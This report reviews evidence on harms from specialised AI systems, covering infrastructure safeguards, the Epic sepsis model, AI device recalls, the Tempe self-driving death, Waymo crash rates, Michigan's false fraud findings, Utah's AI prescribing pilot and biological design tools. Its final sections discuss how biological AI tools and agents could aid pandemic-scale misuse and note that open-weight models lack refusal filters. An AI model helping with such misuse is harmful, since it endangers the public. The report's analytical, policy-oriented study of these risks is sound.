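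The lack of known AI accidents is only weak evidence that none have happened. Crichton and colleagues found in 2024 that infrastructure operators had established ways to report cyber incidents but no clear way to report AI failures that did not involve an attack. There was also no agreed definition of an AI incident. If a dosing model reacted badly to a faulty sensor, the utility might record only a sensor fault. Government risk assessments did not make up for the missing reports. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the official template for these assessments did not fully address how likely a risk was.

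Attackers are also starting to use AI to find weaknesses, break into devices and target industrial controllers, according to *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report from the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group. The group held four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and made 18 recommendations, including stronger basic cybersecurity. Much of this threat may come from general-purpose models, so the report strengthens the case for protecting small utilities but doesn't show that specialised AI is dangerous.

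AI can also make infrastructure safer. US energy officials told Federal News Network that AI was helping them find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (*Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). Nobody has good records of how many accidents AI prevents.

### Is adoption outrunning the safeguards?

With so few accidents to study, most warnings rely on trends and comparisons. In *Load-Bearing*, a December study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it from the risks. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which exposed them to cyberattacks they still struggle to stop. They think the stakes are higher this time. When a model fails at a bank, a customer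 might get an unnecessary fraud alert, but when an AI control system fails at a utility, people may lose power or water.

Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace some human workers gradually, leaving fewer people who could step in during a failure or undo a bad decision. They also point out that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since data centres need electricity, water and telecommunications. A grid operator that relied on a remote AI service to help restore power could therefore lose that service during a blackout.

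Their central recommendation is that governments and companies build in resilience now, by applying established practices for introducing new technology into critical systems, before AI becomes so embedded that removing or repairing it is prohibitively expensive. The internet comparison supports this advice, since adding security to old equipment has proved slow and costly. The comparison is less useful for estimating how much harm AI will do, because an internet connection gives attackers anywhere in the world a possible way in, while a forecasting model on a closed network does not.

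The Internet Security Alliance, an industry association, reached a similar conclusion by asking senior security professionals at large organisations. Its president, Larry Clinton, says they came from defence, finance, health care, energy and information technology, and each answered the same four questions about their own sector. Staff then used AI tools to look for common findings. Clinton lists eight, including that adoption is moving faster than oversight even in the best-prepared organisations, and that annual inspections cannot keep up with systems that change between them.

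In another of the eight findings, all five reviews placed the risk mainly in what surrounds a model, such as its permissions, its data connections and the tools it can use. This supports the view that deployment matters more than the model. It also makes the problem more manageable, because organisations already know how to restrict what staff and software may do. In physical industries, though, the reviews found that isolating a faulty component often means interrupting the service. A bank can suspend one program and keep its branches open, but a utility may have to either keep running a system it distrusts or cut off its customers.

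Agents that can change a process without asking anyone raise a further problem. In the information technology review, Lovejoy (2026) observes that security policies generally assume human decision-makers and predictable software, and such agents fit neither assumption. CISA and its partners describe agents as being used mainly in office networks, so most utilities do not already let them control equipment, and this mismatch is a reason to keep it that way.

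The Internet Security Alliance's reviews are better evidence of what security chiefs worry about than of how often AI fails. The five sectors they cover do not include water or transport. GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment and has tens of thousands of suppliers, provided the energy review, *Trusted AI for the Energy and Industrial Sector* (2026). Its view may differ from that of a rural power company. The reviews recommend incentives over mandates, a position the alliance has long held.

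### How engineers limit the danger

Engineers have long had to build safe systems from unreliable parts, and many of their methods apply to AI. The most important is a separate safety system. At the waterworks, this could be a second chlorine sensor wired to a simple switch that stops the pump when chlorine rises above a fixed level. The switch does not learn, so engineers can test it thoroughly, and it works however badly the AI model behaves.

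A second approach is to limit what the AI can do. The waterworks could let its software vary the dose only within a narrow range, or only recommend a dose. CISA and its partners advise against giving AI active control of physical equipment without human involvement, and warn that a problem may escalate before operators notice it. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The International Society of Automation (2025), a professional body for automation engineers, proposes "bright-line criteria" to separate acceptable from unacceptable uses of AI in industrial control. EU law also distinguishes between AI systems that are safety components and those that are not.

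Operators also need a way to do without the AI. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance, so that a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control when the model's performance falls too low. They also suggest sending data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. A forecasting model can still work this way, and an intruder who takes it over cannot use it to reach the pumps. Operators should try new systems on test equipment before using them in a working plant. The agencies also suggest asking first whether an established, simpler technology would do the job.

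These measures address much of the concern about the chlorine doser. They work less well where stopping is dangerous. A waterworks can shut off a dosing pump for an hour while the town draws on stored water, but a grid operator cannot switch off the grid to investigate a strange forecast. Human approval also gives limited protection if the approver has seen 500 false alarms that year.

Official standards are still incomplete, and the guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. They acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address office systems, that AI may not meet the safety certification rules for industrial equipment, and that it is unclear whether current methods for explaining a model's decisions are good enough for critical infrastructure.

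The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a profile for critical infrastructure, which will add more detailed advice to its general framework for managing AI risk. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in an April concept note, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. They want the profile to cover systems that fail safely or lose performance gradually while alerting a supervisor, as well as monitoring for conditions outside those in which a system has proved reliable. Such monitoring could have helped with the Texas winter. The project's web page, NIST's *Concept Note*, last updated on 7 April 2026, contains only this plan and an invitation to join the discussion.

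### What small operators cannot do

Much of this advice is hard to follow without engineers to spare. CISA and its partners recommend keeping an inventory of AI components, logging inputs and outputs, regularly testing systems by attacking them, and holding review meetings with suppliers and governance boards. At a water authority with one employee, that person would have to do all of this as well as run the plant.

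Crichton and colleagues identify five disadvantages for small operators: less money, fewer skilled staff, less data, weaker networks for sharing information and little influence over standards. Data is a problem even for a utility that can afford the software. Small utilities often have old or custom-built equipment that produces few digital records, and a model trained on the same type of machine elsewhere may not work on theirs. Testing AI that controls physical equipment can be too expensive or even impossible, and a utility can take its systems offline only for short periods.

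These disadvantages also make small operators less likely to use AI. Crichton and colleagues expect adoption to remain concentrated among the richest organisations, which are better able to manage it. This weakens the claim that AI accidents are most likely at small utilities. The exception is AI built into a purchased device, which a utility can switch on without the money or expertise needed to build a model. CISA and its partners tell operators to demand details of any built-in AI and the ability to disable it. A national power company can insist on that in a contract, but a town buying a single controller will probably have to accept the supplier's terms.

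Avoiding AI is also risky. Crichton and colleagues argue that small operators need AI that detects cyberattacks, because attackers will use AI against them. Using AI to monitor a network for intruders is much safer than using it to control a pump, provided the detector cannot shut anything down by itself.

Small operators can install some of the best protections without software expertise, such as a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose or a valve that someone can close by hand. Manual operation is harder to maintain, because it requires regular practice and a trained person on call every night. The smallest utilities may have kept their manual skills because they automated less, but they may have nobody to take over if their one operator is ill.

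Small operators need outside help with the rest. Crichton and colleagues recommend more mutual assistance, like the American electricity industry's scheme in which cybersecurity specialists help other companies during an emergency. They also suggest that large operators vet products and share the results. Suppliers could do much of the testing once for all their customers, although any fault they missed would then reach every customer.

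## What harm have specialised systems done in medicine, transport and public services?

There is much more evidence about specialised systems in hospitals, on roads and in benefit offices than in power grids and waterworks. Researchers can check a hospital's software against its patients' records, American companies must report crashes involving their self-driving cars, and people can sue a state that wrongly accuses them of fraud. The record includes a death on an Arizona road, tens of thousands of false fraud accusations in Michigan, and a hospital alarm that missed two-thirds of patients with the condition it was meant to detect. There is also good evidence that one self-driving system crashes less often than human drivers do.

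### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to many of the largest American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model to estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula that combined information from the patient's record, such as test results and medication, into a score. Staff could receive an alert when the score passed a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

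In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes across 38,455 hospital stays. About 7 per cent of the patients developed sepsis. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The model scored 0.63, where random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

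At a threshold score of 6, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. Only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so 88 per cent of the alerts were false. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis.

The study measured missed warnings, not injuries, and nobody knows how many patients the model harmed, if any. Doctors can diagnose sepsis without an alert, but they might take a low score as reassurance or, after enough false alarms, ignore a high one. The benefit also seems to have been small, since the model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

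Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. Later evidence supports the researchers. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three studies covering more than 900,000 patients and arrived at 0.65, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

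*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests another reason for the gap. The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors usually order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could score well in Epic's tests partly by detecting infections that doctors already suspected.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four American health systems, where it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at all four. But when set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, it still produced roughly three to seven false alarms for each real one, because most patients do not have sepsis. Utilities have the same problem when predicting rare faults. The results also exclude the 10 to 30 per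 cent of sepsis cases at each site in which patients met the criteria within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available.

Catching 60 per cent of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more cases or receive far more alerts. Because the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, repeated alerts add to the burden. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found about 24 false alerts for each true one when it counted every score separately. Wong and colleagues recommend testing the model locally and silencing repeat alerts for a time.

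By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 healthcare organisations, many of which may run several hospitals, were still using the original, four years after the Michigan study.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Companies need clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell many kinds of medical AI, including most software that interprets scans. Nearly all of these products use a route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This route does not require a new trial on patients.

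Many companies therefore publish little clinical evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) found reports of clinical performance studies for about half of the approved AI devices. For another quarter, the documents recorded that no such study had been done. Most of the studies used existing data, and only 2 per cent involved randomised trials. Even a good test of accuracy may not show whether patients fare better, which companies have almost never tested, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

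*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent) a total of 182 times. The manufacturers attributed 109 of these recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

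*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined an overlapping group of 903 devices up to August 2024. Devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to have had a recall as those with one.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
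| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| No information | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

These differences may have other causes. Manufacturers recalled 12 per cent of products that combined software with hardware but only 2 per cent of software-only products, and some of the recalls may have had nothing to do with AI. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences between products, the gap between devices with and without clinical studies shrank. For a typical scanning device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9 per cent chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7 per cent if it had one, but both estimates were very uncertain. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link. Devices without clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of recall, but this analysis did not adjust for hardware.

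A manufacturer may recall a device as a precaution, so a recall does not mean that the device hurt anyone. The manufacturer may fix the problem with a software update.

Recall data give little support to the idea that small developers cause most of the problems. Publicly listed companies made 53 per cent of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92 per cent of the recalls and nearly 99 per cent of the recalled units. Large companies' products may not be more dangerous, however, because these companies sell more units and probably have more staff looking for faults. Among recalled devices, those from smaller listed companies were the most likely to lack clinical validation, at 97 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for established listed companies and 40 per cent for private companies.

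### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates major transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash.

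| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software identifies an imminent collision but holds back from emergency braking |
| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down |
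| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it ignored her earlier movement when predicting her path, so it failed to predict that she would walk in front of the car. Uber had added the one-second pause before braking to prevent false alarms from making the car brake hard. The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving to stop the two systems from interfering with each other.

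That left only the operator to prevent the crash, and the operator had been looking at a phone. The investigators named this distraction the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one.

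Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. A lack of safety staff is one of the main worries about small developers, but Uber was worth tens of billions of dollars and could easily have afforded them.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Waymo, which carries paying passengers without anyone behind the wheel, has a much more encouraging crash rate. The best independent comparison with human drivers is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police, and in 81 per cent fewer crashes that caused injuries.

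The institute's researchers had to adjust for differences in reporting to make this comparison fair. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported, while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage until the rules changed in 2025. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes on public roads, then kept only those they judged an ordinary driver would have reported. Of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars, 22 per cent remained. These included 64 involving Waymo's cars in driverless operation, compared with about 200 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

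Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. No other company's rate could be calculated, because only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage.

Waymo's own analysis is more recent and covers far more driving. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), the company counted more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. It calculated that its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer causing any reported injury. The figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its figure for injuries is almost the same as the institute's.

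The Tempe crash and Waymo's record both involve specialised systems that large companies built to do the same job. Waymo's results are evidence about its own cars and are no reason to trust those of a competitor that publishes no mileage.

### False fraud accusations in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using new software called MiDAS to manage benefits and look for fraud. The main contractor was Fast Enterprises, a company that sells software to governments. The system compared what people had told the agency about their work and earnings with what employers had reported. If the records didn't match, it sent the person a questionnaire, and if nobody replied within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without staff looking at the case.

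Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The software sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March appeared to have done both at once. The agency could demand the money back with a fine of four times the amount, then take it from wages and tax refunds.

People who had done nothing wrong appealed, and lawyers who saw the same pattern in many cases sued the agency in 2015. That August, the agency stopped making fully automated findings of fraud. It later reviewed its decisions and released the results in 2017.

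| How the agency decided | Fraud findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

About 44,000 findings of fraud were false. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but staff still wrongly accused people in more than four in ten cases. The agency refunded about $21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit.

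MiDAS made these findings with fixed, human-written rules. It did not learn from data, so by many definitions it was not AI. A learning system could make the same mistakes if an agency gave it the same power, but the case mainly shows the harm of using software to punish people without a proper check.

Machine learning has also played a part in false accusations. The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, during a scandal in which officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. The Dutch data protection authority later found that using nationality as one of the model's risk factors was discriminatory. Unlike with MiDAS, officials decided who was guilty, often harshly, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the model.

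### Gaps in the record

In each case, someone outside the developer had the means to investigate. Michigan's medical researchers had tens of thousands of patient records, crash investigators had the car's data, and the people accused of fraud had lawyers. A clinic with one doctor, or a town council that buys a faulty screening tool, may have nobody who can investigate, so failures of small developers' products are probably less likely to be discovered.

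The records also rarely show how often a system was used. Nobody knows how many patients the 950 medical devices were used on, so it is impossible to calculate recalls per million patients or compare them with doctors' mistakes. The Michigan error rate is the share of accusations that were false. It does not include the honest claimants the software did not accuse or the fraud it missed.

Harm that a system prevents is even harder to count. In an earlier update, Waymo estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. That figure depends on a comparison with human drivers, because prevented crashes leave no record. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a literature review for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, observes that measurable improvements in safety often come with new harms that are slow or scattered, and therefore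 much harder to quantify. For instance, if self-driving taxis lead people to travel further by car, the extra travel could offset some of the benefit of fewer crashes per mile.

Even the best of these records is too small to measure the risk of rare disasters. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only two or three over the distance Waymo has covered. That is too few to compare death rates with any confidence. Waymo's record also can't be used to estimate the risk of a failure that affects every car at once, such as a bad software update.

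The record therefore supports concern about specialised uses more than concern about small developers, since Epic and Uber were both large companies. Epic's model and the Michigan software were far simpler than a frontier model. They caused harm, or could have, because organisations relied on them for important decisions on a large scale. But past failures cannot show that frontier models are less dangerous.

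### Utah's staged test of AI prescriptions

Regulators can also collect evidence before a system is widely used. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health, a start-up, prescribes acne treatments. Patients answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the software chooses from treatments the company has approved in advance. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and only to adults whose acne is not severe. Doctors gradually check less of its work.

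| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | About 500 more | Every prescription, after the software has issued it |
| 3 | Later patients | A sample of prescriptions, afterwards |

Accounts differ on the planned reviews. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which draws on the company's announcement, says the second-stage reviews will be at least weekly. It says doctors will then check 10 per cent of prescriptions each month, and every case that involves a side effect or that the software refers to a doctor. To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, at least 95 per cent agreement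 between the software and doctors, and no serious adverse events.

This design is much better at finding common mistakes than rare ones. Suppose the software causes serious harm to one patient in 1,000. The chance of seeing no such case is about 90 per cent in the first 100 patients and about 55 per cent in the first 600, so a system with this fault would probably reach the third stage. If it then issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were dangerous, a 10 per cent sample would miss all five about 59 per cent of the time. Reviewing every reported side effect helps if patients notice the problem and report it.

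Accepting this weakness is sensible for acne creams, because a serious reaction is unlikely. The same schedule would be much less suitable for drugs that can kill. The company hopes to expand, and its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he would like to include patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating influenza and urinary tract infections.

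Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect test. Nolla says clinicians accepted more than 96 per cent of the software's recommendations in earlier cases, but doctors who see a recommendation before deciding may be inclined to accept it. A more convincing test would compare the software's choices with those of doctors who had not seen them.

The pilot provides some of what the other records lack. Nolla must report to the state each month how many patients it has treated and what happened to them. If the company's figures are complete, officials will be able to calculate how often things go wrong. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the software causes.

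Doctors had objected to an earlier Utah pilot, in which software from another company, Doctronic, renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter from 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board. State officials say that board members helped to develop the Nolla pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot still raises questions about federal law, which a state cannot waive, including whether the software is a medical device that the FDA should have reviewed before patients used it.

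## Can a biological model from a small laboratory pose a catastrophic risk?

A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genes, viruses or other biological material. It cannot cause a catastrophe by itself, because somebody would still have to make what it designs, get it to work and release it. But a few of these tools might help an expert create a more dangerous virus, and general-purpose models may soon let many more people use them. Biological AI tools are unusual among specialised systems because a university group can build one on a modest budget, and people fear it could help cause a pandemic.

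Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in early 2026 that nobody had yet carried out a biological attack with AI's help. With no past cases to settle the question, the evidence comes from surveys of the tools, tests on computers and reasoning about what an attacker would need.

### What the tools do and who builds them

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, which biologists write as letters. A protein is a chain of about 20 kinds of amino acid, and their order largely determines the protein's shape, which affects what it does. A model can learn patterns in these sequences much as a language model learns patterns in text.

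| Kind of tool | What the user puts in | What the tool produces |
|---|---|---|
| Structure prediction | A protein's sequence | The protein's likely three-dimensional shape |
| Protein design | A site on a target protein | The sequence of a new protein that should attach there |
| Drug design | A target protein | A small molecule that should bind to it |
| Pathogen property prediction | A virus's genetic sequence | An estimate of a trait such as drug resistance |

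Such tools save a lot of work. Before 2020, finding the shape of a single protein could take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Transformer. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins.

A biological model's output can be used both to protect people and to harm them. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, give the example of a tool that estimates how deadly a new virus is or how easily it spreads. Vaccine developers need that information, but it could also help someone design a more harmful variant.

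Universities build most of the publicly documented tools. Many tools need little computing power, and much of the data is free, including the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures. Biologists also have a strong tradition of sharing their work, as Halstead notes in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, so they often let anyone download and modify their tools.

### How many tools have safeguards

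Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, surveyed biological models released since September 2024 and reported the results in 2026. It searched academic databases for papers that introduced such models and found about 34,000 candidates. A language model screened the titles and abstracts, then the full texts of the papers that remained. The resulting database contains 1,196 models, including frontier language models, which researchers also use for biology.

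Epoch AI then looked for any documented safeguard against misuse, such as blocking dangerous outputs, restricting who can use the model or leaving dangerous sequences out of its training data. The approximate numbers of models in the table are calculated from its percentages.

| Group | Share with a documented safeguard | Approximate number with one |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,196 models | 3.2% | 38 |
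| Frontier language models | 95% | 21 |
| All other models | 1.4% | 17 |

Developers had documented a risk assessment before release for only 2.5 per cent of models, and tests of potentially dangerous abilities for 2.3 per cent. Most of the models in each group were frontier language models.

Many of the other 98.6 per cent of biological models do something harmless, such as predicting whether two proteins will interact, and their developers have little reason to restrict them. Carter and Butchello would make such a tool freely available, and Halstead also thinks that most biological tools carry limited risk. The share of dangerous tools that have safeguards would be a more useful figure, but Epoch AI left the details of safeguards out of its public database and shares them only on request.

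A documented safeguard may not work, either. Epoch AI did not test the safeguards, and it warns that users can easily remove some kinds after downloading a model. On the other hand, the survey may have missed some safeguards, because researchers fully reviewed only 72 prominent models by hand. For the rest, they checked only the safeguards that the software reported. The survey also excluded about 165 papers that researchers would have had to buy individually, and it provides little information about models that drug companies keep private.

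The cost of these models helps explain why so many groups can build them. Among the models whose training compute Epoch AI could estimate, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. One A100 chip running at full speed would finish the smallest run in about five minutes. The largest would occupy 100 such chips for about a year, and Epoch AI puts the cost of a run that size in the high millions of dollars. A frontier model uses roughly a hundred times as much computation as that largest run. About one in five of the models were fine-tuned from earlier ones, which can cost even less than training a new model.

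Compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a biological model is. Epoch AI thinks that good data matters more to progress than compute does, and that compute may matter even less for misuse. Halstead knew of only three models that appeared to exceed the compute threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 order, including the protein model ESM3. Such a threshold mainly captures models trained with a lot of compute, but a small laboratory's model could use little compute and still learn something dangerous from unusual data.

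Small laboratories do not dominate every part of the field. Companies were much more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch AI considered notable, which included the frontier language models.

### Which tools cause concern

RAND Europe, part of the non-profit research organisation RAND, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index in 2025 to try to identify the AI-enabled biological tools that most need attention. The researchers sorted 1,131 tools from 76 countries into eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and selected 57 of the most advanced for closer assessment (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). Most of the 57 had appeared within the previous 18 months.

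The researchers scored each of the 57 tools on abilities that could contribute to misuse and on how mature and available it was, then combined these scores into an overall rating. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a planned service for keeping such ratings up to date, gives the numbers of red and amber tools.

| Rating | Number of tools | Share | Suggested response |
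|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Take action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Assess case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

More than 60 per cent of the red tools were open source, according to Zakaria, which means at least eight of the 13. Transformer reported that the researchers had found no link between a tool's openness and its potential for misuse, which suggests that developers were not withholding the more worrying tools.

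Zakaria presents the index's ratings as a way of choosing tools for deeper testing. They do not measure the probability of an attack, and a tool rated red might turn out to be of little use to an attacker. The researchers deliberately chose advanced tools, so their results do not show that 23 per cent of all biological tools are dangerous.

### Why a design is not yet a weapon

A small company provided the best-known early warning, though it concerned chemistry rather than biology. In 2022, scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery firm in North Carolina, described how they had set their software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including some known chemical weapons. The scientists did not make any of them.

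The exercise showed that a few people could turn a useful tool to a harmful purpose without a frontier model. It left open whether the new molecules would be as poisonous as the software predicted, and whether anyone could make them. A poison also cannot spread from person to person, which limits how many people one release could kill.

Scientists must physically synthesise and evaluate an AI-generated biological design to find out whether it has any practical value or poses any risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe a chain of steps that starts with a malicious intention and an idea. The attacker then needs a digital design, a living organism made from it, a way to grow and test that organism, and a way to spread it. A biological AI tool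 helps mainly with the design.

The later steps require equipment, materials and practical skill. Laboratory workers learn much of this skill by doing the work, and experiments often fail for reasons that no manual covers. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Still, that number is not negligible if even one of them wanted to cause a pandemic.

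In March 2025 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published an assessment of biological AI tools. Fuller (2025) reports in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity; Monitoring and Mitigation Will Be Needed* that the committee found existing tools could design toxins, though the harm would probably be local. None of the tools could design a completely new virus, and their ability to help modify an existing virus or bacterium was limited, partly because the available data were inadequate.

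A later experiment described by Zakaria soon qualified that last finding. Researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then made working viruses from them. These viruses do not infect people, and the researchers still had to build and test them in a laboratory. Experts interviewed by Transformer doubted that even the best virologists could use current AI to design a deadly and highly contagious human virus. They were much less sure how long that would remain true.

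### How agents could combine two dangers

AI could make biological attacks worse by helping experts create something more dangerous than was previously possible. It could also lower the skill needed, so that more people could do what experts already can. Halstead associates the first danger mainly with biological tools and the second with chatbots.

Until recently, these dangers stayed somewhat separate because biological tools were hard to use. Many require programming, carefully prepared data and enough knowledge to interpret the results. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in AlphaFold's public database and struggled to make sense of the entry. A chatbot could explain the terms, but doing anything with the information would still have taken the reporter a lot of effort.

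Agents may remove much of that difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for frontier developers, argues that an agent could select the right tool, prepare the data, run it and explain the output. A novice might then be able to use tools that now require a specialist. An expert could have an agent coordinate many tools at once and perhaps produce designs that would otherwise be impractical. The brief, which the Forum calls preliminary, draws partly on interviews with experts and does not measure these effects.

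If the Forum is right, testing the laboratory's tool and the frontier model separately could miss what they can do together. Harvard University's Belfer Center likewise sees the risk as coming from the combination of frontier models, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing. It considers lower barriers the most immediate danger.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why combining a biological tool with an AI agent matters. Suppose an attacker has to succeed at design, production, testing and release, with a 1-in-10 chance at each. The chance of succeeding at all four is 1 in 10,000. A biological tool that guaranteed a good design would raise this to 1 in 1,000. If an AI agent also doubled the chance of success at each of the other three stages, the overall chance would be 1 in 125. But if the attacker had no chance of producing the organism, even a perfect design would make no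 difference. The calculation treats the stages as independent, which they are not, since a team that is good at one is likely to be good at others.

RAND has begun to test how well agents handle these tools. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier language models two kinds of task, the first of which was to choose a suitable tool. Many models scored about 80 per cent when the question described a function, such as designing a protein. All of them did worse when they had to choose a tool for a more realistic research scenario. Refusals explained part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

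In the second part, agents had to operate two biological tools on simple exercises. They often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandling data or losing track of the task. Giving an agent more biological information did not reliably help, which suggests even a knowledgeable user may have trouble getting good results.

The closed models often refused questions involving dangerous organisms, or an external filter blocked them. These safeguards offer some protection, but not against someone who uses an open-weight model without them.

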